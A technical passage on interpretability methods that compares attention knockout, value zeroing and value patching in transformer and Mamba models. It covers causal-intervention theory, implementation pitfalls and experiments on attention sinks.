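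The same researchers extended the method to speech in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023). They used French words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "livre" and "livres". A model that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") can tell that the noun is plural only from the cue "les". A word covers about 19 audio frames on average, so they zeroed the values of all the cue's frames together. In XLSR-53, a 24-layer speech model, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, notably the 10th, 12th and 15th. Scores were low and uniform in a copy of the model with random weights.

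These experiments support value zeroing over raw attention and over gradient-based scores, which estimate a token's importance from the effect of tiny changes to its vector. None of them compares value zeroing with knockout, so they do not show that it is the better edit.

### Changing one variable at a time

Philosophers and statisticians have worked out what it takes for a manipulation to reveal a cause, and their conditions help to show what each edit isolates. On an interventionist account of causation, $X$ causes $Y$ if some suitable manipulation of $X$ would change $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place on such a manipulation:

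- It alone determines the value of $X$.
- It affects $Y$ only by way of $X$.
- It does not itself result from something that affects $Y$ by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those that lie on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

A drug trial with a placebo effect violates the second condition. Giving patients the drug can help them recover because they expect it to work, even if the drug itself does nothing.

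Whether a knockout meets these conditions depends on what $X$ is. If $X$ is the blocked token's contribution, $\alpha_{ib}v_b$, the knockout removes it but also enlarges every other contribution, which affects the output without passing through $X$. This breaks the second and fourth conditions, as the placebo does. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, require an intervention to be a direct cause of its target "and only" its target. In a footnote, they mention "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables together, and warn that their results do not generally hold for them. A knockout is a fat-hand intervention on the token's contribution, whereas value zeroing, applied to one query, changes only that contribution.

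Now suppose $X$ is the logit $s_{ib}$. Knockout is then a clean intervention, because setting this logit to minus infinity changes no other logit. The other weights do change, but only because this logit changed, so they lie on the path from $X$ to $Y$ and the fourth condition allows this change.

The attention weight itself is harder to intervene on, because the weights must sum to one. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates the problem with the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The hours must add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise means an hour less of something else. If the person exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether the intervention was on exercise or on work. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) makes the general point that when shares must sum to one, no share can change while all the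 others stay the same. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* adds that such data can identify only relative effects, meaning the effect of one component compared with the others.

While a head's attention weights sum to one, no one can measure the effect of attention to "cat" on its own. A knockout measures the effect of attending to "cat" compared with attending to "The" and "sat" in their existing proportions. A programmer can instead zero one weight after the softmax, but the weights then sum to less than one, which an ordinary softmax never produces.

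"Removing attention from a token" is also ambiguous unless we specify where the attention goes. Dong discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol combines one component that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it, so two diets can produce the same total but affect the heart differently. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart. Similarly, the effect of removing attention depends on whether the freed attention goes to a sink with a tiny value vector or to a token with strong content. Knockout redistributes it proportionally, which is only one of many possible rules.

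Dong argues more generally that a manipulation can be well-defined for one effect and not for another, and that researchers should say whether they want the direct or the total effect. The total effect includes everything that follows from the change, while the direct effect is what remains when the researcher holds the intermediate variables fixed. Within one layer, a knockout measures the total effect of the logit, including its effect through the other weights. Value zeroing measures the effect of the token's own contribution with those weights held fixed.

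A cause can have a direct effect but no total effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system in which this happens because the cause acts along two routes that cancel. Similarly, in the earlier example where the blocked value equaled the mean of the remaining values, the growth of the other tokens' contributions exactly offset the loss of the blocked token's contribution.

The encyclopedia also gives a genetic example that is closer to laboratory practice. One group of genes produces a trait, but if it stops working, a normally inactive second group takes over. Disabling only the first group would therefore suggest that it does not matter. A geneticist can avoid this mistake by keeping the second group inactive while varying the first. Value zeroing resembles this experiment because it prevents the other tokens from compensating within the layer, whereas knockout resembles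 disabling only the first group. The comparison is imperfect because the backup genes respond specifically to the loss, while a softmax rescales the weights of all the other tokens whether or not they carry a substitute.

Both philosophers' conditions and both edits so far assume a complete break with the variable's normal causes. Eberhardt and Scheines also describe softer interventions, such as raising people's incomes by a fixed amount while their education and background continue to matter. Attention has a close counterpart. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generating models, adds $\log \eta$ to a sink's logit, with $\eta$ between zero and one. The logit still depends on the query and key, but the sink's weight falls from $a$ to

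$$\frac{\eta a}{1 - a + \eta a}.$$

If the sink has 80% of the attention and $\eta$ is 0.1, it keeps about 29%, not 8%, because the softmax rescales the weights after the reduction. Repeating the edit with different values of $\eta$ shows whether the outcome changes gradually or only when the sink's attention is close to zero. These edits still redistribute attention to other tokens, and stronger suppression redistributes more.

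### Redistribution as a side effect or as part of removal

Researchers who regard redistribution as a side effect usually want to measure the token's own contribution. For example, the claim that information moves from the subject to the end of the sentence is about what the subject supplies. Attention knockout also increases the contributions from "is" and "owned", which confounds a test of that claim. Value zeroing avoids this confounder within the edited layer.

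The opposing argument is that if "cat" were missing from a softmax head's input and the other keys and values were unchanged, the weights on "The" and "sat" would be exactly those that knockout produces. On this view, leaving half of the attention on a token whose value is zero is stranger than sharing it among the remaining tokens.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows this logic to estimate how much an earlier step in a model's written reasoning affects later text. It simulates removing a step by setting the attention weights on its tokens to zero and renormalizing the rest, in every head of a layer. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation. The later steps were written and processed while the model could attend to the earlier one, so their keys and values still contain some information from it. A knockout also leaves every remaining token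 at its original position, whereas deleting text would move the later tokens closer to the start.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different causal questions. Redistributed attention is part of the effect of making a token unavailable, but it confounds an estimate of what the token contributes. Problems arise when a paper uses one test to support a conclusion that needs the other. Geva and colleagues used a knockout to support the claim that "critical information passes from the subject to the last position", which is a claim about contribution. Their comparison of subject tokens makes the claim credible, but the 60% figure combines the effect of losing the subject with the effect of increased attention to everything else.

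The argument from missing tokens is also weaker for sinks than for ordinary words. Many training sentences don't contain "cat", so a language model's heads often operate without that word. But in a model with full attention, every query can attend to the first token, so a head that relies on that token to absorb unused attention has never operated without it. Knocking it out creates a situation that doesn't normally occur, even though the resulting weights sum to one.

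Knockout is the more natural choice for hypotheses about the attention share itself. *Progressive Cramming* examines whether the model does worse on other tasks because of the attention its compressed vector receives. The vector could do harm by adding unhelpful content or by drawing attention away from the rest of the text. Knockout removes the content and returns the attention to the rest of the text, so it can detect either kind of harm. Value zeroing removes only the content. If knocking out the vector restored performance and zeroing its value did not, the lost attention would be the more likely cause. The paper uses only knockout, at single layers and at growing ranges of layers, which can show where the harm arises but not which mechanism causes it.

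### Zero, mean and donor values

When the attention weights are held fixed, the researcher must still choose what replaces the blocked value. Zero may not be a neutral choice, because an ordinary word may never produce a zero value vector in that head. The edit may then affect later layers by giving them an unusual input as well as by removing information, so part of the measured effect would come from the edit itself.

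The objection is weaker for a head with a sink whose value is close to zero, because later layers regularly receive almost no output from that head. It is stronger when the token normally supplies a large vector to every query, or when all the values share a common component that zeroing removes.

Zero is the right reference value for some engineering questions. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which studies how to simplify networks, treats removing a whole attention head as one case of replacing its output with a constant. Zero is the natural constant for permanently deleting the head, because a deleted head adds nothing. But zeroing a token's value does not reproduce deleting the token, because the token still receives attention weight, which a deleted token would not.

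Replacing the value with a mean answers part of the objection, because the mean keeps whatever the averaged values have in common. The choice of mean matters a good deal. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* replaces the value with zero, the mean value across tokens, or a blend of the original and that mean. The mean across tokens weights every token equally, so it differs from the attention-weighted mean that would reproduce a knockout. The two means can be far apart in a head with a strong sink. A researcher could also average the values at the same position over many inputs, which removes what is specific to one text and keeps what is typical of the position. Like zero, though, an average may not resemble any value the head has received.

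A donor value comes from another run of the model, so it is a vector the model can produce. But it also carries information of its own, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the original content, the addition of the donor's content, or both. Donor values are therefore better for testing whether the specific content matters than for testing whether the model needs any content at all.

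Zheng and colleagues found this difference in their robot policy, which plans 50 actions at a time and represents each as a token. Over 250 trials, zeroing the values of the first and last action tokens did not reduce the robot's success rate, which rose by an estimated 2.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.3). Replacing the same values with those from another observation lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on which of three donor observations they used. The robot apparently didn't need these values, but the wrong ones may have done some harm. With only one donor, the estimated drop could have varied more than twofold depending on which was chosen.

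They also replaced the values of two other action tokens, near the start of the plan, and success fell by 25 to 28 points. This control shows that the replacement can do serious damage, so the small effect at the first and last tokens does not come from a weak edit. The control is not a perfect match, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again. It therefore executes both control actions but never the last action in the plan.

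Donors can differ from the original in length as well as direction, so a patch from a token with a much longer value may cause damage through its size alone. Zheng and colleagues ruled out this explanation for these results by rescaling. For the start-of-text token, they designed separate replacements of the direction, the length and both.

Which donor values are typical depends on the token's role. Fesser and colleagues replaced the values of sinks in image models with values from other sinks and from ordinary tokens. For sinks with near-zero values, substituting another sink's value had little effect, as did zeroing, but substituting an ordinary token's value disrupted the model's final representations. This makes sense because many queries give such a sink most of their attention, so an ordinary value there adds a large vector to each query's output. A researcher who used only ordinary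 donors might conclude that the sink carried important content, when the edit had added content to a sink that had almost none.

Sinks with values of ordinary length behaved differently. Zeroing their contribution changed the representations, which showed that the model used it. Replacing a sink's value with another sink's had a substantially smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's. This showed that much of the contribution was interchangeable, apparently because it was similar from one sink to another.

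A donor can also be too similar to the original. If a researcher patches the values for "Beats Music" with those from a sentence about another company that Apple owns, the model may still answer "Apple", even if it took the owner's identity directly from those values. A null result is informative only if the donor differs in the property under test. Here the researcher should choose a company with a different owner, check that the model names that owner correctly in the donor sentence, then measure the probabilities of both names after the patch.

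## Applying the edit in a real model

A researcher can accidentally run a different edit from the one they chose, because the versions differ by only a line or two of code. The code also has to specify which queries, heads and layers to edit, and some newer architectures change what the edit does.

### Before or after the softmax

Zeroing the blocked weight after the softmax gives the same result as a knockout if the code then rescales the other weights to sum to one. Without the rescaling, it has the same effect as value zeroing for a single connection.

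In the pseudocode below, `s` holds one query's logits in one head, `V` holds the value vectors and `b` is the blocked token. Each version starts from the unedited `s` and `V`.

```python
# Knockout, before the softmax
s[b] = -inf
out = softmax(s) @ V

# Knockout, after the softmax
w = softmax(s)
w[b] = 0
w = w / sum(w)
out = w @ V

# Value zeroing for this query only
w = softmax(s)
w[b] = 0
out = w @ V

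# Value zeroing for every query that uses V
V[b] = 0
out = softmax(s) @ V

# Value patching for every query that uses V
V[b] = v_new
out = softmax(s) @ V
```

If a paper reports only that it "zeroed attention", the edit could therefore be either a knockout or value zeroing. A formula doesn't always make clear which edit was used. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* writes its causal mask as a factor multiplying the softmax's output. But the mask is 0 for permitted tokens and minus infinity for forbidden ones, and those values make sense only if the code adds them to the logits.

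Software documentation is sometimes clearer. The comments in *intervention.rs*, a file in candle_mi, a Rust library for studying models' internals, specify that a knockout adds minus infinity before the softmax. The library's other two edits multiply a weight by a factor or set it to a chosen value, and both act after the softmax and then renormalize the row. Setting a weight to zero in this library therefore has the same effect as a knockout. Renormalization can also change the value the researcher chose. If a token's weight is 0.2 and the researcher sets it to 0.5, the row adds up to 1.3, and renormalizing reduces the weight to 0.38.

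Adding $\log g$ to a logit, with $g$ between zero and one, weakens a connection instead of cutting it, as in the earlier example of sinks in image-generating models. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) uses this form to learn which time series influence one another. It adds a small constant to $g$ to keep the logarithm finite, so a closed gate still lets a little attention through. With a constant of 0.001, a token that had 80% of the attention would keep about 0.4%.

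Wang (2026) proves in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that multiplying the value vector by $g$ is equivalent to applying the renormalized edit and then multiplying the head's output by the fraction of attention that survives. For one blocked token, this fraction is $1-a+ga$. When $g$ is zero, the fraction is $1-a$, so value zeroing gives the knockout output multiplied by $1-a$.

Partial suppression is sometimes more useful than complete removal. *AtMan* (2023) explains a model's predictions by suppressing input tokens. Its explanations were better when it partially suppressed a token along with similar tokens than when it masked single tokens entirely. If only one token is masked, its near-duplicates can still supply much of the same information.

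Some versions of these edits need access to the attention weights, which fast attention code usually doesn't store. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that can read and change these weights in many models, but only with a slower implementation called eager attention. Knocking out attention through the mask doesn't require this access, and neither does zeroing values for every query, because the mask and the value vectors are inputs to the attention code.

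A researcher can also apply value zeroing for one query without the attention weights if the fast code returns $L$, the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The researcher runs the attention step with and without the mask, then multiplies the knockout output by $e^{L_{\text{masked}} - L_{\text{unmasked}}}$. This factor equals $1-a$, so the product is the value-zeroing output.

### Queries, heads and shared values

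A logit belongs to one query and one key, but every query that attends to a token uses the same value vector. In "Beats Music is owned by", setting one logit to minus infinity for the query at "by" cuts one connection. Zeroing the value of "Music" in the same head removes its contribution to "is", "owned" and "by", and to "Music" itself, since a token can attend to its own position. If the two edits give different results, the cause may be the number of connections cut rather than redistribution. A fair comparison uses the single-query version of value zeroing, or a knockout that covers the same set of queries.

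Both scopes are valid, but they test different claims. Cutting only a token's connection to the final token tests the direct route between them, while cutting its connections to all later tokens also blocks routes through other tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) cut only connections to the final token, as Geva and colleagues had done. An earlier study of the same type of model had blocked each token from all future tokens.

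The scope of the edit can also vary within a paper. In some models, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks the final query from attending to parts of the prompt, such as the worked examples. In models with a separate encoder and decoder, it blocks every decoder position from attending to them. The second edit cuts many more connections, so a larger effect there would not by itself show that the model depends more on the examples.

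To test whether information reaches the final token by any direct route at a layer, a researcher has to block every head in that layer, because any unblocked head can carry it. Blocking one head tests only that head's role. In candle_mi, a knockout covers all heads in all layers unless the researcher specifies otherwise.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. NVIDIA's documentation for its version of GPT-OSS lists the number of query heads and the number of key-value heads as separate settings. If a model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, zeroing one stored value vector changes the output of four query heads. A researcher who wants to edit only one of those heads has to either change its copy of the value vector after the code has copied the shared values to each query head, or set that head's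 attention weight for the position to zero after the softmax without renormalizing.

Value patching has the same problem, since all four heads receive the donor value. A knockout avoids this problem because each query head computes its own logits, but editing a key changes the logits of every head in the group.

When the model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for each new token. A stored value that has been zeroed therefore affects every token the model generates afterward. The code must reapply a mask, however, for each new token that should not attend to the blocked one. If the edit affects only queries inside the prompt, candle_mi can apply it once and reuse the stored result.

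### Layers, leakage and frozen weights

A knockout at one layer may have no effect even if the final token depends heavily on the blocked token. The information may have reached the final token at an earlier layer, which Geva and colleagues call "information leakage", or it may arrive later, either directly or through a token in between. For this reason, they blocked attention across windows of layers.

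They tested windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Blocking more layers lowered the probability of the answer further, but information from the relation words still arrived before information from the subject. The exception was a single-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation words had no noticeable effect. They suggest that several layers may process this information, so blocking only one removes too little.

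Endy and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in Mamba. Small windows produced short, sharp drops, which became deeper and smoother as the windows grew. In their smallest models, a window of nine layers covered 37.5% of the network and did much more damage than in larger models. With smaller windows, these models behaved more like the larger ones. When comparing models, it is therefore better to measure a window by its share of the network's depth than by its number of layers.

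Wide windows also make it harder to tell which layer matters. If one layer carries all the relevant information, every nine-layer window that includes it will show a drop, so a graph with one point per window would show a plateau nine layers wide. Repeating the test with a narrower window around the plateau can show whether a single layer is responsible.

Blocking the direct connection in any window of layers, even all 48 in GPT-2, leaves the indirect route through "owned" open. If the model still gives the answer when the direct connection is blocked in every layer, that connection is unnecessary, but the company's name may still be essential.

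Editing a window of layers complicates value zeroing too, because the attention weights match the original run only at the first edited layer. In later layers, the other tokens may gain or lose attention.

A researcher can prevent this by freezing the attention weights, which means recording them in an unedited run and using them in place of the new ones during the edited run. For a 1,000-token text in a model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, the full set contains about 1.15 billion weights, or 2.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the edit affects only the final query, the researcher has to store only one row of weights per head, because no other token can attend to the final one and so all the others keep their original vectors.

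Freezing the weights also changes what the test measures. A token can influence an answer by supplying content or by changing where later heads attend. If the subject's value helps a later head find the right word, freezing that head's weights hides this effect. Freezing is appropriate for testing whether content alone carries the effect, but it underestimates the total influence of a token that also guides later attention.

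### Learned sink logits

GPT-OSS needs a different renormalization step because it has learned sink logits. In the code that Unsloth's training guide reproduces, the model adds the sink as an extra column of logits and drops that column after the softmax.

Wang measured how much attention the sink receives in the 20-billion-parameter version, using eight passages of 1,024 tokens. The sink received an average of 48% of the attention in the 12 layers that attend only to recent tokens and 34% in the 12 layers with full attention.

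A knockout multiplies every remaining share, including the sink's, by $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the blocked token's share. Suppose the sink has 0.48, the blocked token has 0.20 and all other tokens together have 0.32. After the knockout, the sink has 0.60 and the other tokens have 0.40, so the sink gains 0.12 of the 0.20 that the edit freed.

Applying the knockout after the softmax gives the wrong answer here if the code divides by the sum of the visible weights. That sum is 0.32, so the other tokens would get all of the attention instead of 0.40, and the head's output would be 2.5 times its correct length. The correct divisor is $1-a$, which is 0.80 in this example. Making the edit before the softmax avoids the problem, as long as the softmax still includes the sink logit.

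Custom attention code can omit the sink. According to Hugging Face's documentation, PyTorch's standard fast attention function does not support GPT-OSS because the sink requires direct access to the logits. With Flex Attention, another fast method, the code adds the sink's effect afterward, using the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A researcher who replaces the attention function and leaves out the sink changes every head in the model, including those outside the test.

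The first token still matters in a model with a learned sink. Wang found that it received 9 to 17% of the attention in six of the full-attention layers. Its value vectors in those layers were 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so knocking it out would remove a sizable contribution.

### Sigmoid attention and Mamba

In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own logit, and the weights need not add up to a fixed total. Setting one logit to minus infinity makes that weight zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Knockout and value zeroing therefore have the same effect when applied to a single connection.

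Mamba models have no softmax over tokens either. They read a text in order and maintain a running state in which earlier information gradually decays. The output at token $i$ can still be written as a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point, with weights

$$M_{ij} = Q_i\,H_{ij}\,K_j.$$

Here $K_j$ controls how token $j$ enters the state, $H_{ij}$ is the decay between the two tokens, and $Q_i$ controls how token $i$ reads the state. Endy and colleagues set $M_{ij}$ to zero. No other entry changes, so their "Mamba knockout" is closer to value zeroing than to a transformer knockout, which renormalizes the remaining weights. However, Mamba-2, the newer of the two designs they tested, rescales the layer's combined output before the final projection, so removing one contribution can still change the size of the others.

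They tested 672 factual sentences that all of their main models completed correctly, mostly applying the edit to windows of nine layers. As in GPT-2, blocking information from the subject to the final token in the later middle layers consistently lowered the probability of the right answer. In Mamba, this drop cannot come from other tokens receiving larger weights in the first edited layer. The drop is therefore good evidence that the subject's own contribution matters in these models, but it does not show how much of the drop in GPT-2 comes from redistribution.

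The other results differed between architectures. GPT-2 relied on the relation words in early layers, and the Mamba models in later ones. Blocking the first token seriously impaired GPT-2 but had little effect on the Mamba models. Endy and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that attention sinks are stronger in models that normalize their attention.

Redistribution could also explain part of the difference at the first token. If they used Geva and colleagues' original edit on GPT-2, knocking out the first token enlarged all the other weights, while the Mamba edit enlarged none. They describe the transformer method as "zeroing the attention weights", which does not make clear which version they ran. Repeating the GPT-2 test without renormalization would make the comparison fairer.

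In the original Mamba design, blocking the final token's connection to itself across the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been, and this result remains unexplained. Blocking a connection still has a causal effect when it improves the answer, so recording the direction of each change as well as its size is useful.

Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's features by how quickly their information about earlier tokens decays. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. This is the expected result if the slow-decaying features carry information over long distances.

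Setting $M_{ij}$ to zero in a Mamba layer leaves one route open, because it does not affect the layer's short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. This matters most when the blocked token is close to the query. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain the convolution's role.

### Common failures

A knockout can leave a query with no tokens to attend to, which makes the softmax divide zero by zero. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) points out that this never happens in an ordinary transformer because every query has at least one visible token. It happens easily in an experiment because the first token can attend only to itself, so blocking attention to it from every query leaves its own query with nothing to attend to. The candle_mi function that blocks all attention to a position has this effect when the position is the first one.

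With a true minus infinity, the failure is usually obvious. The first token's output becomes NaN, the computer's marker for an undefined number, and by the next layer every later token's output is NaN too. Blocking attention to the first token in that layer does not help, because a weight of zero times NaN is still NaN. The usual solution is to leave each token's connection to itself intact, or at least the first token's.

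A large negative number can hide the same mistake. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses −1,000,000 in place of minus infinity, which works well as long as some token remains visible. If the code replaces every logit in a row with that number, the softmax spreads attention evenly over all the tokens, including later ones that should always be blocked. If the code adds the number to every logit instead, the softmax cancels it and returns almost the original weights. In both cases the output looks normal, even though the query receives information when it should receive none.

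Precision becomes a problem when the blocked token has almost all the attention. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, weights above about 0.998 round to 1, so dividing the other weights by $1-a$ divides by zero. Dividing by the sum of the remaining weights is safer, and masking before the softmax is safer still, because the softmax then recomputes the small weights from their logits. A typical symptom is a very large effect that changes when the researcher repeats the run at higher precision.

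Even an accurate calculation can be hard to interpret in this situation, because the new output depends on tokens that had received almost no attention from the head. Researchers who exclude such queries, as Zheng and colleagues did, should report how many they dropped and at which layers.

Weights that do not sum to one can mean that a renormalization step is missing, but there are other possible causes. GPT-OSS rows sum to less than one because the code drops the sink's column. Dropout, which randomly removes weights during training, also changes the sums if the researcher leaves the model in training mode. The expected sums are as follows, where $p$ is the sink's share before the edit.

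| Edit | Ordinary softmax | Learned sink logit |
|---|---|---|
| None, or value zeroing through `V` | $1$ | $1-p$ |
| Attention knockout | $1$ | $1-p/(1-a)$ |
| Weight set to zero, no renormalization | $1-a$ | $1-p-a$ |

### Checks before the main run

Some errors still produce plausible numbers. Dumas describes an update to a widely used model library that made Llama and Qwen layers return a single array instead of a tuple of outputs. This caused silent bugs in many experiments, because code written to take the first item of the tuple now took the first text in the batch. The nnterp library therefore checks several things whenever it loads a model, including whether attention weights sum to one and whether an intervention changes the output. These checks can miss subtler errors, so a researcher should also test the specific edit.

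- **Run an edit that should change nothing.** Add a mask of zeros, or replace a value vector with itself. The output should match the unmodified forward pass exactly, or within rounding error if the edit requires different attention code. Any larger difference comes from the code that makes the edit.
- **Run an edit that must change something.** Block a token with a substantial weight and a value far from the mean of the others, then confirm that the head's output changes by the amount the algebra predicts. Without this check, an edit that never reached the model would look like a null result.
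- **Inspect the edited row.** The blocked weight should be zero after a knockout and unchanged after value zeroing through `V`. The row should have the expected sum, and the weights in unedited heads of the same layer should be the same as before.
- **Compare the tokens before the edited query.** In a model that reads only backward, nothing at an earlier position should change at any layer. A difference there usually means that the code has edited the wrong position or damaged the causal mask.
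- **Repeat the unedited run.** This shows how much the outcome varies without any edit.

Zheng and colleagues' robot experiments show why the last check matters. On fixed camera observations, the unedited model reproduced its actions exactly, and every edit changed them measurably. But in complete trials, two runs of the same policy had different outcomes in 7 to 11% of cases, because the graphics processor did not always add numbers in the same order and small differences grew as the robot moved. These differences were not visible in the unedited policy's totals, which were 113 successes in 250 trials both times. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each edit only with the unedited trials from the same execution.

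## Comparing the two edits where the mechanism is known

Even a correctly applied edit can be hard to interpret in a large model, because researchers rarely know in advance what a head is doing. Fesser and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by training small transformers on two tasks they designed, one that requires a head to sometimes contribute nothing and another that requires one token's content to reach every other token. They applied attention knockout, value zeroing and value patching to both models, so we can check each result against what the task requires.

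### A head that must sometimes contribute nothing

The do-nothing model is a single attention head with no MLP. Each input is a sequence of 32 tokens, and each token is a vector of 64 numbers. The first token is the same in every sequence, and the others are random. At some positions the correct output equals the input, so the head has to add nothing, and we call the query idle. At the other positions the correct output is zero, so the head has to add the negative of the input, and we call the query active.

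After training, idle queries gave the first token 99.29% of their attention on average, while active queries gave it 1.22%, compared with 3.13% for an even split. After the output projection, the first token's value had a length of 0.063, about 1/125 the length of an ordinary value (7.872). The ordinary length makes sense because an active query has to cancel an input whose length is typically about 8.

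Fesser and colleagues ran each edit on 64 batches of 256 new sequences. Each change in the table is a root-mean-square per number, which is the length of the change in a 64-number output divided by 8.

| Edit to the first token | Mean squared error | Change for idle queries | Change for active queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Value zeroing | 0.0187 | 0.0078 | 0.0006 |
| First token's value from another sequence | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
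| Attention knockout | 0.144 | 0.4995 | 0.0811 |
| Ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.9792 | 0.0805 |

The formulas for the head's output closely match these numbers. Value zeroing changes the output by $-av$. For an idle query, this predicts a change of $0.9929 \times 0.063 / 8$, or 0.0078, which the researchers measured. The error fell slightly, from 0.018694 to 0.018669, presumably because the correct contribution is zero and the edit removed a small excess.

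Inserting an ordinary value changes the output by $a(v^{\text{new}} - v)$. Since $v$ is tiny, the predicted change is $0.9929 \times 7.872 / 8$, or 0.977, and the measured change was 0.979. The connection can therefore carry a lot of content, but it normally carries almost none because the value at the attended position is almost zero.

A knockout changes the output by $a(m - v)$, which here is nearly $am$. The measured change implies that $m$, the mean of the remaining values, had a length of about 4.0, half that of an ordinary value. An even average of four perpendicular values of ordinary length would have about that length, while an even average over all 31 remaining tokens would have a length of only 1.4. Most of the freed attention therefore probably went to a few tokens.

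The same changes predict the errors. Suppose that half of the queries are idle and that the changes are unrelated to the errors the model already makes. The knockout should then give an error of

$$0.0187 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.4995^2 + 0.0811^2) \approx 0.147,$$

and the ordinary value should give 0.501. The measured errors were 0.144 and 0.500.

An average attention weight can mislead, as it does for the active queries. They give the first token an average weight of 1.22%, so inserting an ordinary value should produce a change of 0.012, but the measured change was almost seven times as large. The measured change is a root mean square, which counts large changes more heavily, so a few active queries probably gave the first token a large share of their attention.

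The knockout raised the error almost eightfold, while value zeroing did not raise it at all. The results differ because the first token's content adds almost nothing, but the model relies on that token to absorb attention from queries that have nothing useful to retrieve. A researcher who ran only the knockout might wrongly conclude that information flows from the first token, and one who ran only value zeroing might wrongly conclude that the connection is dispensable.

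The first token is the same in every sequence, so in a single-layer model its value is also the same. Replacing that value with the one from another sequence therefore adds no evidence about the sink, but it does confirm that the patching code makes no unintended changes.

A head could also produce a zero output if the sink's value canceled the other tokens' contributions. Fesser and colleagues prove that this possibility disappears as the sink's share of attention approaches one. In the trained model, the other tokens hold only 0.7% of an idle query's attention, which leaves at most about 0.06 to cancel. If the cancellation had mattered, value zeroing would have raised the error.

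### Why a softmax head needs a sink

The sink in the do-nothing model emerged from training, so another training run might have found a different solution. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that some tasks require a softmax head to form a sink. In his task, the model averages the preceding tokens at a trigger and outputs zero everywhere else. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every single-layer softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ will, in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of sequences, give the first token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at all non-trigger positions.

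Ran-Milo did not run either edit, but we can work out from his proof what each would do. The first position can attend only to itself and its correct output is zero, so its projected value cannot be longer than $\eta$. Zeroing that value therefore changes no output by more than $\eta$.

When the query is at the second position and that position is not the trigger, knocking out the first token leaves only the second token to attend to. The second token's weight becomes one, so the head outputs its value in full, although the correct output is still zero.

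That value can be close to zero only in rare cases. If it were close to zero for a sizable share of possible tokens, some pair of those tokens would differ in just one number. If each token in the pair were placed just before a trigger at the third position, the correct averages would differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But the model's outputs would both lie almost exactly along the trigger's own value vector, and for a suitable choice of the differing number they could not match both averages. The theorem therefore predicts that the two edits will disagree in every sufficiently accurate single-layer model, with knockout doing damage that value zeroing cannot do.

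The proof also covers other kinds of attention in which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases the weight on an existing one. It does not cover ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to a fixed total. In Ran-Milo's sink-free model, every score is zero at non-trigger positions, and each token after the first gets equal weight at the trigger. The first token always gets zero weight, so knocking it out or zeroing its value would change nothing. Knockout and value zeroing have the same effect on any single ReLU connection, as they do in sigmoid attention.

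His experiments match the theory. He trained single-layer models on sequences of 16 tokens and tested them on 1,000 sequences with the trigger at position 8. The softmax model gave nearly all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU model gave it almost none and was about as accurate. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head gave the first token almost no attention. This is consistent with the weaker theorem for deep models, and it means researchers should measure the sink's share of attention separately in each head.

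The theorem concerns outputs of exactly zero, but Fesser and colleagues found that sinks also form under weaker conditions. In a version of the do-nothing task, they varied the share of idle queries from 10% to 90%. A sink formed every time, most quickly when about half the queries were idle. Sinks also formed when the head only had to shrink its output for idle queries instead of removing it.

Related evidence comes from Wang, who added a learned sink logit like the one in GPT-OSS to language models with up to 350 million parameters. This reduced the prediction loss by 0.0185 nats in the smallest models, 0.0052 at 124 million parameters and 0.0103 at 350 million, though the standard error of the last figure was nearly as large as the figure itself. A gate that depended only on each token's own value left the ordinary sink in place, whereas a mechanism controlled by the query removed it.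 This is the expected result if the sink exists to let individual queries opt out of attention.

### A token whose content must reach every other token

The broadcast model has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and every token can attend to every other. The source is the token whose vector extends furthest in a fixed direction. The model must add a rotated copy of the source's vector to every token's vector. The source changes position from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find it by its content.

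In the trained model, the source received an average of 92.90% of the attention in layer 1 and 96.68% in layer 2. Fesser and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured the error in the final output.

| Edit | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zeroing the source's value | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Knocking out attention to the source | 0.59 | 2.27 |
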